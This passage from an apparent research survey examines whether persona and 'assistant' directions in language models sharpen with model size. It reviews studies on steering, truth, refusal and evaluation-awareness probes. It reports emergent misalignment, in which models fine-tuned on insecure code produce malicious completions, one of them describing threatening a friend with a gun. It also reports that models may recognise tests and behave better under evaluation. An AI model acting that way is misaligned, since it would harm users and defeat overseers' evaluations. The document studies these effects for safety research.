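| Method | 0.6B | 8B | 14B |
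|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that names the trait | 6.87 | 8.63 | 8.81 |
| Prompt that describes the trait in detail | 7.90 | 9.35 | 9.27 |
| Earlier neuron steering (NPTI) | 9.28 | 9.83 | 9.81 |
| IRIS | 9.60 | 9.89 | 9.90 |

Wei and colleagues point out that the existing methods scale unevenly. For conscientiousness, the detailed prompt scored 9.28 at 8B but only 8.63 at 14B. They argue that IRIS improves steadily, but its average rose by only 0.01 from 8B to 14B, while the average for earlier neuron steering fell by only 0.02. Both methods score so close to the maximum that these changes mean very little. The variance of IRIS's scores fell from 0.25 at 0.6B to 0.06 at 14B, but scores near the maximum have little room to vary.

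When a prompt named the trait, the gap between the two ratings was 0.87 for the 0.6B model and 2.81 for the 14B model. When Wei and colleagues used IRIS to change the models' activations directly, the gaps were 3.60 and 3.90. The smallest model could therefore express personality traits almost as strongly as the largest when steered, and size seems to have improved the response to prompts far more than the effect of steering.

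This would distort a measurement of the Assistant Axis across sizes, because Lu and colleagues use system prompts to produce the other personas. If a 0.6B model hardly responds to an instruction to be a ghost, its ghost responses will have nearly the same activations as its Assistant responses. The measured separation would then grow with size even if the small model represented both characters clearly. The judge's filter would remove many such responses, but the remaining roles would probably be the easier ones to play.

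### Side effects on other abilities

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the group that developed persona vectors) studied how steering affects a model's other abilities in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*. They applied the earlier neuron-steering method to five Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They tested each model on six benchmarks, first without steering and then with each of ten personalities (the high and low ends of the Big Five traits).

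They defined two statistics for trends with size. Both start from the change in accuracy that a personality causes:

ΔAcc = accuracy with the personality − accuracy without it

The direction trend is the rank correlation between ΔAcc and the logarithm of the parameter count. It is positive if personalities help larger models more, or harm them less. The sensitivity trend replaces ΔAcc with the average size of the change, ignoring its sign and dividing by the accuracy without steering:

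sensitivity = average of |ΔAcc| / (accuracy without steering), over the ten personalities

Neither statistic can describe an effect that rises and then falls with model size, as Chen and colleagues found for reasoning. On BBH (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems), the typical change in accuracy was largest at 7B and much smaller at 14B, where it was close to noise. If an effect grew at each step from 0.5B to 7B and then fell to its lowest value at 14B, the rank correlation would be exactly 0, the same as for an effect with no pattern.

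The rise up to 7B is partly because the 0.5B model had little accuracy to lose. Without steering, it scored only 11.7% on BBH and 14.1% on GSM8K. Dividing by the unsteered accuracy overcorrects for this. A 5-point loss on GSM8K counts as 35% for the smallest model but less than 6% for the largest, which scored 89.6%.

The fall at 14B is harder to dismiss, because the largest model had the most accuracy to lose. Chen and colleagues think that larger models' reasoning depends less on personality. If they are right, steering would change a large model's character while leaving its reasoning intact, and this result would be some of the best available evidence for statement (c).

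The alternative is that the same steering changed the 14B model's personality less. Chen and colleagues rely on earlier validation of the method to show that it changes personality, so their results can't rule this out. Steering still had a large effect on instruction following at every size, but that effect seems to come from the intervention itself rather than from any trait. In the 7- to 9-billion-parameter models of four families, all ten personalities improved instruction following by 10.9 to 15.1 points, including personalities that are opposites of each other. The effect at 14B shows that steering still does something at that size, but not that it changes the model's personality as much as at 7B.

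### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on insecure code can cause it to behave badly on unrelated prompts, an effect called emergent misalignment. One explanation is that the training shifts the model from the Assistant towards a more malicious character. If so, the effect is a rough test of how the Assistant relates to other personas.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) looked for the effect in GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each open model on insecure code and another on secure code, and repeated this with a second random seed. The models then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". For that opening, a copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, and the copy trained on insecure code wrote about threatening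 the friend with a gun.

Another language model scored each completion from 0 to 10 for alignment. The table gives the average score after secure code minus the average after insecure code. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, base | 671B | 1.34 | 2.29* |
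| Qwen3 235B | 235B | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70B | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Qwen3 30B, base | 30B | 0.34 | 1.00* |

The other seven open models, with 4 to 120 billion parameters, didn't show the effect. Only the two chat models above 200 billion parameters showed it with both seeds. GPT-4o also showed it in a separate replication, and Schreiber and Goldstein cite an outside estimate that it has 200 billion parameters. Across all 13 models, the effect correlated with the number of parameters at 0.67 (p = 0.012). When they trained the models on medical data instead of code, the correlation was 0.90.

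This is a real trend in behaviour over a very wide range of model sizes, but how parameters are counted matters. Schreiber and Goldstein counted all the parameters in DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3 235B, but these are mixture-of-experts models that use only about 37 billion and 22 billion parameters per token, respectively. Llama 3.1 70B uses all 70 billion and showed the effect with only one seed, so there is no threshold in the number of parameters used per token. Width doesn't explain the pattern either, since Qwen3 235B is half as wide as the Llama model.

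The length of training is another possible explanation. Schreiber and Goldstein saved each model every few steps during a 40-step run, and found that the misalignment usually appeared after the model had nearly mastered the coding task. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the last safe point was step 8, when it had learned at least 93% of the task. In Llama 3.1 70B, the last safe point was step 28. Larger models may finish learning the task sooner, so the same 40 steps overtrain them more. If so, some of the smaller models might become misaligned in a longer run.

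Post-training also makes a difference. The DeepSeek base model is the same size as the chat model, but its effect was about half as strong and appeared only after step 36. More generally, models that started out better aligned deteriorated more, even after controlling for size. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that some models concentrate their alignment along a single direction, so disturbing it does more damage. If they are right, a strong effect would indicate a sharper direction, but one produced by alignment training rather than size. They measured only behaviour, so this suggestion remains untested.

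Results from smaller models conflict. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 study by Dickson and colleagues of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, in which the larger models tended to be less misaligned (p = 0.07). They also cite work by Chua and colleagues, who trained Qwen3 models on harmful medical advice and found that the 32B model gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time and the 8B model between 0% and 9%. But training the same 32B model on insecure code had no effect. Within this range, the training data seems to determine whether there is a trend with size.

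### Writing the user's turn

Chat models learn from conversations between a user and an assistant, but almost always write as the assistant. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) tested how they write as the user. They let a model answer a question, then added the marker that opens a user's turn and let the model continue. A language model judged whether the continuation was a genuine follow-up, meaning that it reacted to the answer as a user might. The judge agreed fairly well with human annotators (κ = 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

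A model has to stop being the Assistant to write a plausible user's turn, so larger models might do this better if they separate the two speakers more clearly. Shekkizhar and colleagues tested eight models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 series, which cover a wider range of sizes than the models in any of the steering studies.

When the models always chose the most likely next token, they almost never wrote a genuine follow-up. The highest rate for any model on any of the five benchmarks was 14.7%, for the 9B model. Sampling more randomly, at a temperature of 1, produced more follow-ups:

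| Qwen3.5 model | GSM8K accuracy | Follow-ups, GSM8K | Follow-ups, GPQA Diamond | Follow-ups, IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 41.6% | 13.7% | 16.2% | 27.7% |
| 2B | 62.2% | 4.7% | 7.6% | 21.7% |
| 4B | 86.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 25.0% |
| 9B | 89.5% | 7.7% | 19.7% | 36.0% |
| 27B | 95.8% | 22.0% | 35.9% | 30.7% |
| 35B (3B active) | 95.8% | 5.5% | 2.5% | 13.3% |
| 122B (10B active) | 95.9% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 25.3% |
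| 397B (17B active) | 96.8% | 18.0% | 12.1% | 43.7% |

Accuracy rises at almost every step, but the follow-up rates show no such pattern. Their rank correlations with total parameter count are 0.00 on GSM8K, −0.24 on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and 0.29 on IFBench (instruction following). Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that this ability doesn't scale with size.

That may be slightly too strong, because the three largest models are mixture-of-experts models. Ranking the eight models by the parameters they use for each token gives positive correlations of 0.38, 0.36 and 0.60, though none is significant with only eight models. Counting active parameters weakens the apparent trend in emergent misalignment and strengthens this one. A size series of dense models would avoid the choice between total and active parameters.

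The failures also give some indication of how firmly models hold to the Assistant's role. On the benchmarks, 78.5% of the Qwen3.5 models' user turns repeated the original question, while 70.2% of those from OpenAI's GPT-OSS models repeated the Assistant's answer under the user's name. Repeating the answer looks much more like an inability to leave the Assistant's role, and the Qwen3.5 models hardly ever did it. Because the difference is between model families, it probably comes from training.

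The benchmarks are another reason for the low rates, because a user who has just received the right answer to a mathematics problem has little reason to reply. In real health conversations, the 2B model wrote genuine follow-ups 36.7% of the time.

Shekkizhar and colleagues then gave the 2B model further post-training to make it a better collaborator over several turns. They used about 5,000 examples and never trained it to write the user's turn. With the most likely token chosen at each step, its follow-up rate on IFBench rose from 1% to 48%, compared with 9.7% for the 397B model. The training also reduced its accuracy on GSM8K, a math benchmark, from 62.9% to 40.3%. A version trained by reinforcement learning kept its accuracy and reached a follow-up rate of 10%, about the same as the 397B model's.

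## Similar scaling claims about truth, refusal and evaluation awareness

Few researchers have measured a persona direction across several model sizes, but several groups have done so for directions that represent whether a statement is true, whether a model will refuse a request, or whether a prompt comes from a test. They used the same tools, mostly differences of means, linear probes and steering. Their results show how well a trend with size holds up when other researchers measure it in different models or at different layers, but they can't replace measurements of the assistant direction.

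### Truth directions

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) made an early claim that a direction gets clearer with model size. They gave simple true and false statements, for example about which country a city is in, to Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and recorded the activation at the closing full stop.

The models represented statements comparing two numbers differently at each size. In the 7B model, the statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for statements with "larger" and statements with "smaller", so a direction found on one set would mislabel the other. In the 70B model, a single direction separated true from false statements in both sets.

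Marks and Tegmark attribute the 13B result to features that correlate with truth in one set of statements and with falsehood in another. For example, a model may represent how closely Paris and France are associated. A close association makes "Paris is in France" true and "Paris is not in France" false. A probe that has learned association therefore appears to detect truth in affirmative statements but fails on negated ones.

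The main improvement with model size was in how well a direction generalized to new kinds of statement. In both the 13B and 70B models, probes trained on number comparisons classified statements about Spanish vocabulary as true or false with over 95% accuracy.

The change in steering effect between 13B and 70B depended on the method used to find the direction. Marks and Tegmark pushed activations along each direction while the model labelled statements as true or false. On their scale, 0 means the push had no effect, and 1 means the model accepted false statements as confidently as true ones. For directions found on statements about cities, the effect of a trained probe rose from 0.13 at 13B to 0.55 at 70B, while the effect of the difference of means fell from 0.77 to 0.58. For directions found on number comparisons, both methods had a larger effect at 70B.

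Later work supports part of the claim. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. They used a lenient threshold for success, any AUROC above 0.5. The probes succeeded on no topics in Llama 2 7B, four each in Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, five in Llama 3.1 70B, and all six in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. Bao and colleagues relate this to the models' general capability. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the newer 8B model matched the older 13B one, and instruction tuning added a topic with no change in size.

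Some of the differences may also come from the choice of layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. On affirmative statements about cities, the probes were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, the same probes labelled almost all negated statements wrongly. They got both kinds right only in the middle layers. At layer 12, in the middle of this change, a general truth direction and a direction that flips with the word "not" each explained about a third of the truth-related variance.

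Bao and colleagues tested this model at layers 12 and 13, so its result of four topics out of six may reflect those layers more than the model as a whole. In Llama 2 7B, their method for choosing a layer found a clear peak for only one topic, so they had little basis for choosing a layer for the other five. If smaller models handle negation later in the network, testing one layer per model would make them look worse than they are.

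Poulis and colleagues also found that probes trained on simple facts failed when the truth of a statement depended on counting, such as how many of five listed cities are in Germany. This happened in all four models they tested, so larger size didn't fix the problem, at least between 2 and 9 billion parameters.

Even a small network can develop a truth direction. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) produced one in a single-layer transformer, using training text in which true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements. The network first memorised individual facts and began to separate true from false only after much longer training. More training could therefore sharpen a direction even in a network of the same size.

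### Refusal directions

Refusal is probably more closely related to the assistant direction than truth is, because post-training teaches the Assistant to decline harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues described a refusal direction in 2024. *AlphaSteer* (2025) defines it as another difference of means, between the last-token activations of prompts that the model refuses and those of prompts that it complies with. Steering along this direction makes refusal more likely.

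*Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (Ali, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests refusal steering on the 7B, 13B and 70B chat versions of Llama 2. Steering had less effect in larger models. At every size, steering away from refusal worked better than steering towards it.

If the assistant direction behaved in the same way, it would count against statement (c), that steering controls behaviour more cleanly in larger models. But weaker steering doesn't necessarily mean a less distinct direction. Ali and colleagues steered one layer at a time, which is a smaller intervention in an 80-layer model than in a 32-layer one. They suspect that the extra computation in larger models reduces the effect of steering. They also don't seem to have scaled the steering vector to the size of each model's activations, as Lu and colleagues did. They fitted a curve with three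 adjustable constants to only three models, so the fit can't test the curve's shape. Steering doesn't always weaken with size even within Llama 2, since most of Marks and Tegmark's truth directions had a stronger effect at 70B than at 13B.

### A power law for evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness worries safety researchers because a model that recognises a test could behave better during it than in ordinary use. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues reported that evaluation awareness follows a power law in model size (*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, 2025).

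They started with 203 synthetic questions, such as whether the model knows it is undergoing an evaluation, each with contrasting answers. At every layer, they took the difference of means between testing and deployment, then computed its AUROC on 400 test and deployment prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, an existing benchmark. A model's result was its best layer's distance from chance:

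strength = the largest value of |AUROC − 0.5| over all layers

In a power law, strength = aNᵇ, where N is the number of parameters and a and b are constants. Chaudhary and colleagues draw a rising trend line but don't give b. Strength can't exceed 0.5, so a rising power law must fail above some size, which limits its use for forecasting.

They describe 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters from four families, but name only ten: five sizes of Gemma 3, two each of Phi-3 and Llama 3.1, and one GPT-OSS model. Of these families, only Gemma 3 has enough sizes to show the shape of a trend.

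Chaudhary and colleagues also tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and found that evaluation awareness didn't rise with size. They left these models out of the main analysis, citing earlier reports that test material had leaked into Qwen's training data. An early plan for the project, posted on a forum as *evaluation awareness scales predictably in open weights*, had named Qwen as one of two model families to examine.

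Excluding a contaminated family can be reasonable, but the evidence of contamination came from mathematics benchmarks, and the excluded family was the one that contradicted the trend. Chaudhary and colleagues kept Gemma 3 27B, although its best layer was also unusually early (the third, compared with the second in Qwen 2.5 32B).

### More sizes within each family

In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) repeated the measurement with the same synthetic questions and benchmark on 11 models, including six Qwen 2.5 models. Manek also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from an evaluation or from deployment. In the table, a depth of 0 is the start of the network and 1 is the end.

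| Model | Peak AUROC | Depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61.0% |
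| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 | 51.5% |

As model size increases, the peak AUROC rises, falls and partly recovers in Qwen (rank correlation −0.09) and falls steadily in Gemma 2. With 400 prompts, an AUROC near 0.73 has a standard error of about 0.025, so the difference between the two largest Qwen models could be due to chance. Sampling error alone can't explain the drop from 3B to 7B in Qwen or the fall in Gemma 2.

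The best layer also varied with model size. It was late in the network in most of the smaller Qwen and Gemma models and early in the larger ones. Manek suggests that large models may encode the testing context more abstractly and make it available in earlier layers.

The probe results don't consistently predict the models' answers either. In Gemma 2, the models with better probes also answered better, but in Qwen the rank correlation was −0.6, and the two models with the highest probe AUROC answered slightly worse than chance.

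To check for contamination, Manek gave each model the first 60% of each of 50 benchmark questions to complete. No model came close to reproducing the endings, and Qwen did hardly better than the others. The benchmark's wording was also harder for every model to predict than that of similar questions, whereas memorisation should have made it easier. This gap was smallest in Qwen 2.5 32B, so the results don't entirely rule out contamination in Qwen, but they weaken the case for excluding it.

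### Why the two studies disagree

Sparse sampling explains part of the disagreement. The six Qwen models form 15 pairs of a smaller and a larger model, and AUROC is higher in the larger model in seven pairs and lower in eight. A study of only two Qwen sizes could therefore have found growth or decline, depending on which two it used. Chaudhary and colleagues tested at most two sizes in three of their four families, and five models in the fourth, Gemma 3. Manek describes their sampling as one or two sizes per family, which overlooks the Gemma 3 models.

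The two studies also chose the best layer by different rules. Chaudhary and colleagues chose the layer whose AUROC was farthest from 0.5, so a layer that ranks the prompts backwards counts as a strong result. Manek chose the layer with the highest AUROC, so such a layer scores low. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), the highest AUROC for Gemma 3 1B is 0.61, at layer 1, but the value farthest from 0.5 is 0.38, at layer 23. The choice of rule barely changes the measured strength here, but it moves the best layer from one end of the network to the other.

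In Gemma 3 4B, the same work finds AUROCs of 0.62, 0.44, 0.75, 0.44 and 0.72 in five consecutive layers. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a stable representation of the testing context shouldn't vanish and reappear like this. However, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) finds almost the same value as the 0.75 peak at the same layer. The peak is probably a real property of that layer's direction, but not a good summary of what the model represents.

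The early peaks in large Qwen models look even less like awareness of anything. Manek numbers layers from 1 and records activations as they enter a layer. By that numbering, the best layer in Qwen 2.5 14B is the first, where each activation depends only on its own token because it has not yet passed through any layer. Manek also computed the directions at answer tokens such as "A" and "B", so the direction at this layer would be little more than the difference between two letters, and an AUROC of 0.754 would reflect which words the benchmark's prompts contain. If the numbering is off by one, the model has still had only one layer in which to combine words.

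This fits other evidence that such probes detect surface features. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) reports that probes trained on benchmark prompts mostly track the prompts' format, and fail when researchers use that format in other contexts. The chat template, the markup that separates the speakers' turns, also matters. Chaudhary and colleagues ran GPT-OSS 20B with three templates, and the default gave a much higher peak than the other two.

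Manek's results are also limited, because they come from one independent researcher's workshop paper, use a single benchmark and stop at 32 billion parameters. Qwen 2.5 is the only family that both studies tested, and both found that evaluation awareness doesn't rise with size in that family. Manek tested different generations of Gemma and Llama than Chaudhary and colleagues did (Gemma 2 instead of Gemma 3, and Llama 3.2 instead of Llama 3.1), so the declines Manek found in those families don't directly contradict the earlier results.

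*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* helps settle this because it covers both generations of Gemma. It uses a subset of the same benchmark.

| Peak AUROC | Manek | *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, chat models | The same work, base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.687 | 0.675 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.707 | 0.755 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.860 | 0.770 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.696 | 0.757 |
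| Gemma 3 1B | – | 0.680 | 0.761 |
| Gemma 3 4B | – | 0.755 | 0.773 |
| Gemma 3 12B | – | 0.810 | 0.696 |

The Llama results match Manek's closely. The Gemma 2 results show an increase from 2B to 9B where Manek found a decline, and the best layer in the 9B chat model is the fourth instead of one near the end. Both the decline in Gemma 2 and the shift in depth are therefore doubtful.

The assistant direction becomes steadily more distinct with size in the Gemma 3 chat models, as Chaudhary and colleagues' power law would predict, but not in the base models of the same sizes. If this holds up, the increase comes from how post-training affects models of different sizes, not from extra parameters alone.

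### Concepts in general

A single concept may be unrepresentative. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, studied about 1,000 words in 23 base models from six families, with up to 32 billion parameters. They placed each word in a neutral sentence and in five others that emphasised, for instance, the word's category or the feelings it evokes, and recorded how far and in what direction its activation moved.

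This gives each model a pattern of which words move alike. Hu and colleagues compared these patterns with that of Qwen 2.5 32B, the most capable model in the set, using a measure that works for models of different widths. Similarity to Qwen 2.5 32B correlated at 0.779 with a model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Its correlation with the number of parameters was only 0.314 and not statistically significant. With a second measure, which compares the main directions of movement, the correlation with size was higher (0.665), but MMLU was still the better predictor (0.808).

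A smaller model can be more capable than a larger one because companies train their models differently. Ministral 3 3B, which Mistral made by compressing a 24-billion-parameter model, scores 70.7% on MMLU, compared with 54.8% for Llama 2 13B. Llama 3.1 8B also outscores Llama 2 13B, after training on about 15.6 trillion tokens instead of 1.8 trillion. This may be why Bao and colleagues found that its truth directions were as general as the larger model's.

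Similarity to Qwen 2.5 32B is an imperfect measure of how distinct a model's concepts are, though. Smaller Qwen models may resemble it because they share much of its training, and a model with very distinct concepts could arrange them differently. The study also leaves out post-training, so it can't show anything about the finished Assistant.

Hu and colleagues also found that no single direction captures most of how words move when the sentence around them changes. The leading direction accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variance. Words differed systematically in how they moved. Abstract words, for example, moved in more varied directions than concrete ones. An instruction to play a role also changes the context. If it moves answers about mathematics differently from answers about grief, the assistant direction is an average over these movements, and a larger model could have a more orderly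 pattern of movements without the average describing them any better.

### What carries over to the assistant direction

The truth results suggest that an effect of size might appear when a direction is tested on new examples. In a small model, a direction can separate the examples used to find it and still fail on others. Suppose a researcher finds an assistant direction by contrasting the Assistant with ghosts, bards and talking dogs. The Assistant's tone is more sober than theirs, so the direction may partly measure sobriety. It could then misclassify an equally sober tax inspector as the Assistant, just as an association probe mislabels "Paris is not in France". If larger models represent the speaker more abstractly, such errors should become rarer with size, even if the small model's direction already separated the Assistant from the original characters almost perfectly.

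Truth is easier to compare across model sizes than the Assistant character, because researchers can give every model the same correctly labelled statements, such as "Paris is in France". Whether a response is in character depends on how well the model plays the Assistant, which changes with size. It is also more obvious why a truth direction would become more distinct with size, since larger models learn more facts and a model can't represent the truth of a fact it hasn't learned. By contrast, even a small chat model has seen a great many examples of the Assistant in post-training.

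The effect of instructions probably carries over to the Assistant Axis. Poulis and colleagues compared truth directions from bare statements with directions from the same statements preceded by a question about whether they were correct. For simple facts, the two were almost perpendicular in the early and middle layers, while directions from differently worded questions were very similar to one another. Unrelated filler text also changed the direction, but less. These shifts make it more plausible that part of the Assistant Axis reflects the role-play instruction, which larger models tend to follow more closely.

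## What training contributes and what size contributes

Models of the same size can represent the Assistant quite differently. For example, the default Assistant lay at one end of the first component of persona space in Llama 3.3 70B but not in Llama 3.1 70B. One explanation is that data and training create the assistant direction, and size only affects how much a model learns from them. If so, a trend with size across released models could just reflect differences in training.

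### The persona selection model

The persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues set out in February 2026, is the most developed account of where the Assistant comes from. It builds on the idea that a model learns to write many characters in pre-training and that post-training refines one of them. It adds that this character's traits largely determine how the chat model behaves.

On this account, each post-training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. This would explain emergent misalignment, since someone who secretly puts security holes in code is probably malicious in other ways too. When the user in the training examples asks for insecure code, writing it is consistent with being helpful, and the broad misalignment doesn't appear.

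Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect post-training to reuse characters from pre-training. First, post-training may teach a model little that is new. The evidence for this is mixed. They cite one study in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, and another in which small models appeared to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch. Second, reuse is an easy way to fit the post-training data. Nearly all of it is dialogue in which one speaker acts like a helpful, knowledgeable person, and a base model can already write such a character. Training probably favours adapting an existing mechanism over building a new one.

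Comparisons of base and chat models mostly support the view that chat models reuse the base model's features. Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually work well on its chat version, and one study that Marks and colleagues cite found that under 1% of features were specific to the chat model. However, Marks and colleagues warn that reused features may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would lead researchers to overestimate reuse.

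If the persona selection model is right, much of the assistant direction should exist before post-training, and how distinct it is should depend on which characters appear in the pre-training text. The account makes no direct prediction about size.

Proponents of the persona account are unsure whether it will hold as post-training grows. Much more post-training would give a model more opportunity to learn goal-directed behaviour that doesn't belong to any persona. Models might also reuse personas less if developers trained them for tasks unlike anything people do, such as interpreting industrial sensors or running hundreds of factories at once. Marks and colleagues had not noticed the account becoming less predictive during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they had not measured this.

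More post-training could even make the Assistant less distinct. In one experiment, a user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task it likes if a coin lands heads and one it dislikes if the coin lands tails, but the message stops just before the result. When Claude continued the user's message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants of this prompt, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Marks and colleagues consider one possible explanation, that the Assistant's traits affect everything the model writes. If those traits also affect how the model plays characters such as pirates and ghosts, post-training could define the Assistant more precisely while making the other characters more like it.

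### The assistant direction before post-training

Lu and colleagues looked for the Assistant Axis in base models in two ways. In one, they ran responses that the Gemma 2 27B chat model had written in its various roles through the corresponding base model, then repeated the principal component analysis on the base model's activations. The resulting components were nearly identical to the chat model's.

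This is good evidence that the main differences between characters come from pre-training, but weaker evidence about the Assistant, because the components depend only on the roles. The base model also processed the chat model's text instead of generating its own, so the result shows that it can distinguish a bard from a consultant, but not that it would play either the way the chat model does.

In the second test, Lu and colleagues steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B along axes computed from their chat versions. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the team gave them openings to complete, such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". They collected 400 completions of each opening at each steering strength and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 sort them into categories.

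Steering towards the Assistant produced more speakers with supportive or professional jobs, such as therapists and consultants, and fewer with a spiritual or religious purpose. The speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Traits like *energetic* and *anxious* became less common in Gemma, while traits like *creative* and *curious* became less common in Llama.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis comes mainly from helpful human characters, and that post-training later adds associations such as being an AI. Marks and colleagues go slightly further and describe the same axis as existing in the base models. The steering experiment shows that the direction already had a related meaning in the base models, but it doesn't quite establish that the same axis exists there, because the axes came from the chat models. An axis computed from a base model's own responses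 might point in a somewhat different direction. The experiment also provides no measure of separation to compare between the models with 27 and 70 billion parameters.

The LessWrong post *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models* describes a more direct attempt to get an assistant out of a base model. The experiment left all the parameters of Qwen3-4B-Base unchanged and trained only vectors to add to its activations. Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, adjusted these vectors to make a set of example conversations more probable. The simplest version had one vector for each of the model's 36 layers. The best results came from three vectors per layer, or about 276,000 numbers in total, less than 0.01% of the model's parameter count.

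With these vectors, the base model answered questions, followed instructions and referred to itself as an AI assistant. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded several versions on 25 conversation tasks, and the best came close to Qwen's own chat model. Their main weakness was failing to end their turn. One version, trained on only 1,250 examples, typically managed six to eight exchanges before it started writing the user's messages as well.

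So few numbers can't hold much new knowledge, so the base model must already have had most of what it needed to act as an assistant. But the vectors probably don't separate the Assistant from other personas, as an assistant direction would. They were trained on both sides of each conversation, so they may have captured the format of a chat as much as the Assistant's character. With the vectors reversed, the model still wrote conversations but was much worse at ending its turns. Reversing a true assistant direction should have produced a different character.

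The evaluation was also small, and the author's impression of which version was best didn't match the scores. The experiment shows that a fairly small base model can contain a usable Assistant, but it used only one 4-billion-parameter model, so it can't show whether the Assistant is more distinct in larger models.

### Persona vectors during pre-training

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* examines when directions for character traits form. It mainly studies OLMo-3-7B, whose developers published copies saved at many points during training. The researchers tested 17 of these checkpoints for four traits: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour.

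Base models aren't trained to follow system prompts, so the researchers adapted the usual persona-vector method. They described a character called Alex, for instance as someone who intends to cause harm, and had the model continue a passage about what Alex would do with a neighbour's lost wallet. Like Lu and colleagues, they scaled the steering to the size of the model's activations.

Usable vectors appeared after about 0.22% of pre-training. They may have existed earlier, since the method works only once a model can write coherent text that shows the trait. The four traits developed at different rates. Steering towards evil reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, but humour had barely emerged by the end of pre-training. The researchers attribute this to evil being common and simple in web text, while humour takes more skill.

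The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions, so about 9% of their squared length lay along the final direction. They could still steer the fully post-trained chat model, though vectors from later checkpoints generally had a larger effect. The vectors' geometry was only loosely related to how well they steered the model, as with the Assistant Axis in different languages.

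Post-training changed the strength of the vectors' effects but did not replace the vectors. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, reduced only the effect of the impoliteness vector. The effects of the evil and sycophancy vectors fell during direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. A final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers made little further difference.

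The results were broadly similar in a second model, Apertus-8B, where vectors existed at the earliest available checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pre-training. But evil vectors from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on its chat version, so early vectors don't always work after post-training.

None of these four traits is the Assistant, and the researchers didn't compute a direction for it. They suggest that the Assistant is a particular combination of traits formed in pre-training, which fits the persona selection model.

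### What a study at one size can show

Every checkpoint of OLMo-3-7B has the same parameter count, width and depth, so none of these can explain why its persona vectors became more effective. The study therefore shows that training can strengthen a direction without any increase in size, but it doesn't test whether size also has an effect.

Suppose researchers measure the standardised difference, d′, between Assistant responses and other personas' responses in a 7-billion-parameter model at two points in its training. The results would be compatible with several possibilities for a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same text:

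| d′ after | 1 trillion tokens | 10 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 7B model, measured | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 70B model, if size has no effect | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 70B model, if size adds a fixed amount | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 70B model, if size helps only with enough text | 1.5 | 3.0 |

In the last row, the final separation can't be divided into a part from size and a part from training, because the effect of each depends on the other. Increasing the training text from 1 trillion to 10 trillion tokens adds 0.5 to the separation in the small model and 1.5 in the large one. Increasing the number of parameters adds nothing at 1 trillion tokens and 1.0 at 10 trillion.

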